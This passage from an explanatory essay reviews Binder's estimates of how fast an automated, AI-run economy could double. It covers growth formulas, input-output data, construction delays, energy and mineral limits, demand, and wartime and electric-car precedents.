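The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from tiny parts. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of such machines could double in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This is much weaker evidence than the factory figures, because nobody has built a machine that can copy itself as quickly as a fruit fly and also make steel or computer chips. One reader of the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that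 biology does not set a speed limit, since evolution may not have found the fastest design.

### The growth rate of an economy that copies itself

A model with one product shows why the second stage could be so fast. Suppose that one kind of machine makes everything, including more machines, and that yearly output is Y. Running the machines and replacing worn-out ones uses up aY, where a is a share of output. That leaves (1 − a)Y to build new machines. Producing Y requires machines worth kY, so the stock grows each year by

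growth = (1 − a)Y / kY = (1 − a) / k

If a is 0.5 and k is 0.7, growth is 0.5 / 0.7, or 71% a year. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the stock doubles in ln 2 / 0.71 years, or just under one year.

Today's economy grows much more slowly, partly because people consume most of what it produces. If only 5% of the output left over went into new machines, the formula would give 3.6% annual growth. More investment would not help much at present because extra factories would have no workers, but an economy that could manufacture its workers would not have that limit.

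The result depends heavily on both numbers, so the main question is which values describe a real economy. If a were 0.7 and k 1.4, growth would fall to 21% a year, and the stock would take more than three years to double.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast the machines could multiply using US government data on 402 industries. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Other tables record each industry's buildings and equipment. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to forecast American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

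In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work people do, but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. Binder then calculates the mix of industries that can grow fastest together, and in the first part adds costs and delays one at a time. The figures below are for plants that run day and night, with pauses for maintenance.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Growth per year | Doubling time |
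|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 85% | 10 months |
| Robots and computers have to be built | 79% | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel become more expensive | 70% | 12 months |
| Buildings and equipment take time to arrive | 59% | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 32% | 26 months |

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy doubles. Binder assumes $30,000 for a humanoid body and estimates that one server with eight chips could do the thinking of more than 100 workers. That estimate depends on a figure for the brain's computing power with a plausible range that spans a factor of 10,000. But even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in about 18 months, before accounting for the later delays and costs. Most of its output would be ordinary machinery, metal and buildings.

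In later work, Binder suggests that growth could be faster if producers also changed their methods. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Cheap labour could also make old methods attractive again. An American steel mill of 1947, for example, used more workers but less equipment per tonne of steel than a modern one. Binder estimates that the doubling time with such changes would be four to eight months.

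### Why the first doubling would take longer

For the American economy to double every year, machinery would have to rise from about 1% of output to about 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to almost 7%. The United States can't make this change immediately, because it has too few of the machines that make other machines.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition, using energy output as a rough measure of the economy's size. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts from a low level. Electricity output grows more slowly because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. With plausible savings and construction times, energy output takes about four to five years to double. In one typical case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3.

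Binder also tests whether the builders could save time by dismantling existing property and reusing the parts. Even under generous assumptions, this saves at most a few months. Much of that property is housing, which is little use for building factories, and people still need most of the rest.

These estimates start on the day AI can replace every worker, so they do not predict when the growth would begin. They also assume a planner who puts every machine and tonne of steel where it will help growth most. Real investors would build some factories in the wrong place and wait for competitors to test new methods. But by the time AI could replace every worker, companies might already have built many of the necessary machines, which would shorten the transition.

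### Testing the assumptions

The largest assumption is that AI could control machines well enough to do all physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because people have done skilled work through remote manipulators since the 1940s. That history is good evidence that a well-controlled machine can do difficult jobs, but weaker evidence about cost and durability, because operators used the manipulators mainly where people could not go.

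Even a few tasks that AI couldn't do could slow everything else. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth, however productive the rest of the economy becomes. Binder replies that people freed from other work could do those tasks. If people still did one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This reply is strong for tasks that most people can learn, such as cleaning up after a jam, but less convincing for repairing the machines that make advanced chips, because few people can do that and training takes years.

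Chips may be a bottleneck. One reader of the LessWrong version of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that doubling advanced chip production every year could be harder than expanding any other industry, because the supply chain is complex and orders are slow to fill. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but had not investigated the question in detail and accepted that the data might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger category.

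Construction delays are easier to calculate. In the one-product model, let r be the growth rate without a delay and T the number of years between making a machine's parts and using the machine. The machines that start work today came from the smaller economy of T years ago, so the growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gT)

With r at 71%, a one-year delay lengthens the doubling time from one year to about 18 months, and a two-year delay to about two years. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders use some of the materials near the end. Slow construction therefore reduces growth substantially, but leaves it far above today's rate.

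Permits could add years to these delays. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder expects roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation, but his calculations with the shortest construction times assume no permit delays. His main argument is that if one country refused to build an automated economy, another could build one and become far richer. The second country would still need parts and machines from abroad, so a few suppliers acting together might hold it back for some time.

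Minerals seem to be a smaller problem. Mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost have little effect on growth. If the economy grew tenfold, miners would have to use copper ore with so little metal that extraction might take far more energy, but aluminium could replace copper in many wires and motors. One reader warned that extracting gold and silver from ordinary rock at today's volumes would cost more than the whole economy produces, though users would presumably switch to other materials long before that.

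Energy is a more serious limit. Growing the economy several times over with today's methods would use up the cheap oil, and burning coal instead would cause severe climate damage. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, Binder's figure for the doubling time rises from 11 months to about 18. Another reader pointed out that four hours of storage would not make the power supply reliable, and Binder agreed.

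A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* raised a related objection that a solar panel must first return the energy used to make it. Binder estimates in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a power sector built from today's solar panels would take 1.6 years to produce enough energy to replace itself. Panels designed to last one year instead of 25 could perhaps return their energy in about ten days, even with storage and long power lines. But that design uses solar cells that nobody has yet made on a large scale, so the ten-day figure is not evidence about the first few doublings.

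Finally, a lack of demand could limit growth. One reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for at least three doublings. After that, growth might depend on arms races or on projects with no natural limit, though an AI that controlled its own factories would not need customers.

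The best-known economic forecasts are far lower. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% to American output over ten years. Binder replies that Acemoglu largely assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities. Acemoglu estimated the effect of automating a limited share of tasks, while Binder asks what would happen if machines could do them all. Binder accepts that growth may be slow if full automation never happens.

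### Rapid build-outs in the past

American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled every year on average. It more than tripled in 1941 but grew by only about an eighth in 1944. Some of the growth came from switching car plants and their workers to aircraft and engines, which a country can do only once.

Electric car sales in China followed a similar pattern in peacetime. Sales of electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles rose from about 1.4 million in 2020 to about 12.9 million in 2024, doubling every 15 months on average. In 2024 they grew by 36%, and at that rate they would take more than two years to double. Humanoid sales could slow in the same way once makers have supplied the customers that are easiest to reach, such as laboratories and shows.

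In both cases, one industry doubled about once a year for four years by drawing workers, materials and machines from the rest of the economy. A whole economy has fewer outside resources to draw on. American output, adjusted for inflation, rose by about three quarters between 1940 and 1944, a pace that would have doubled it in just under five years. That is close to Binder's estimate for the first doubling of an automated economy, although wartime America had millions of unemployed people to put to work. The second doubling, which Binder expects to take about half as long, has no precedent in a large economy.
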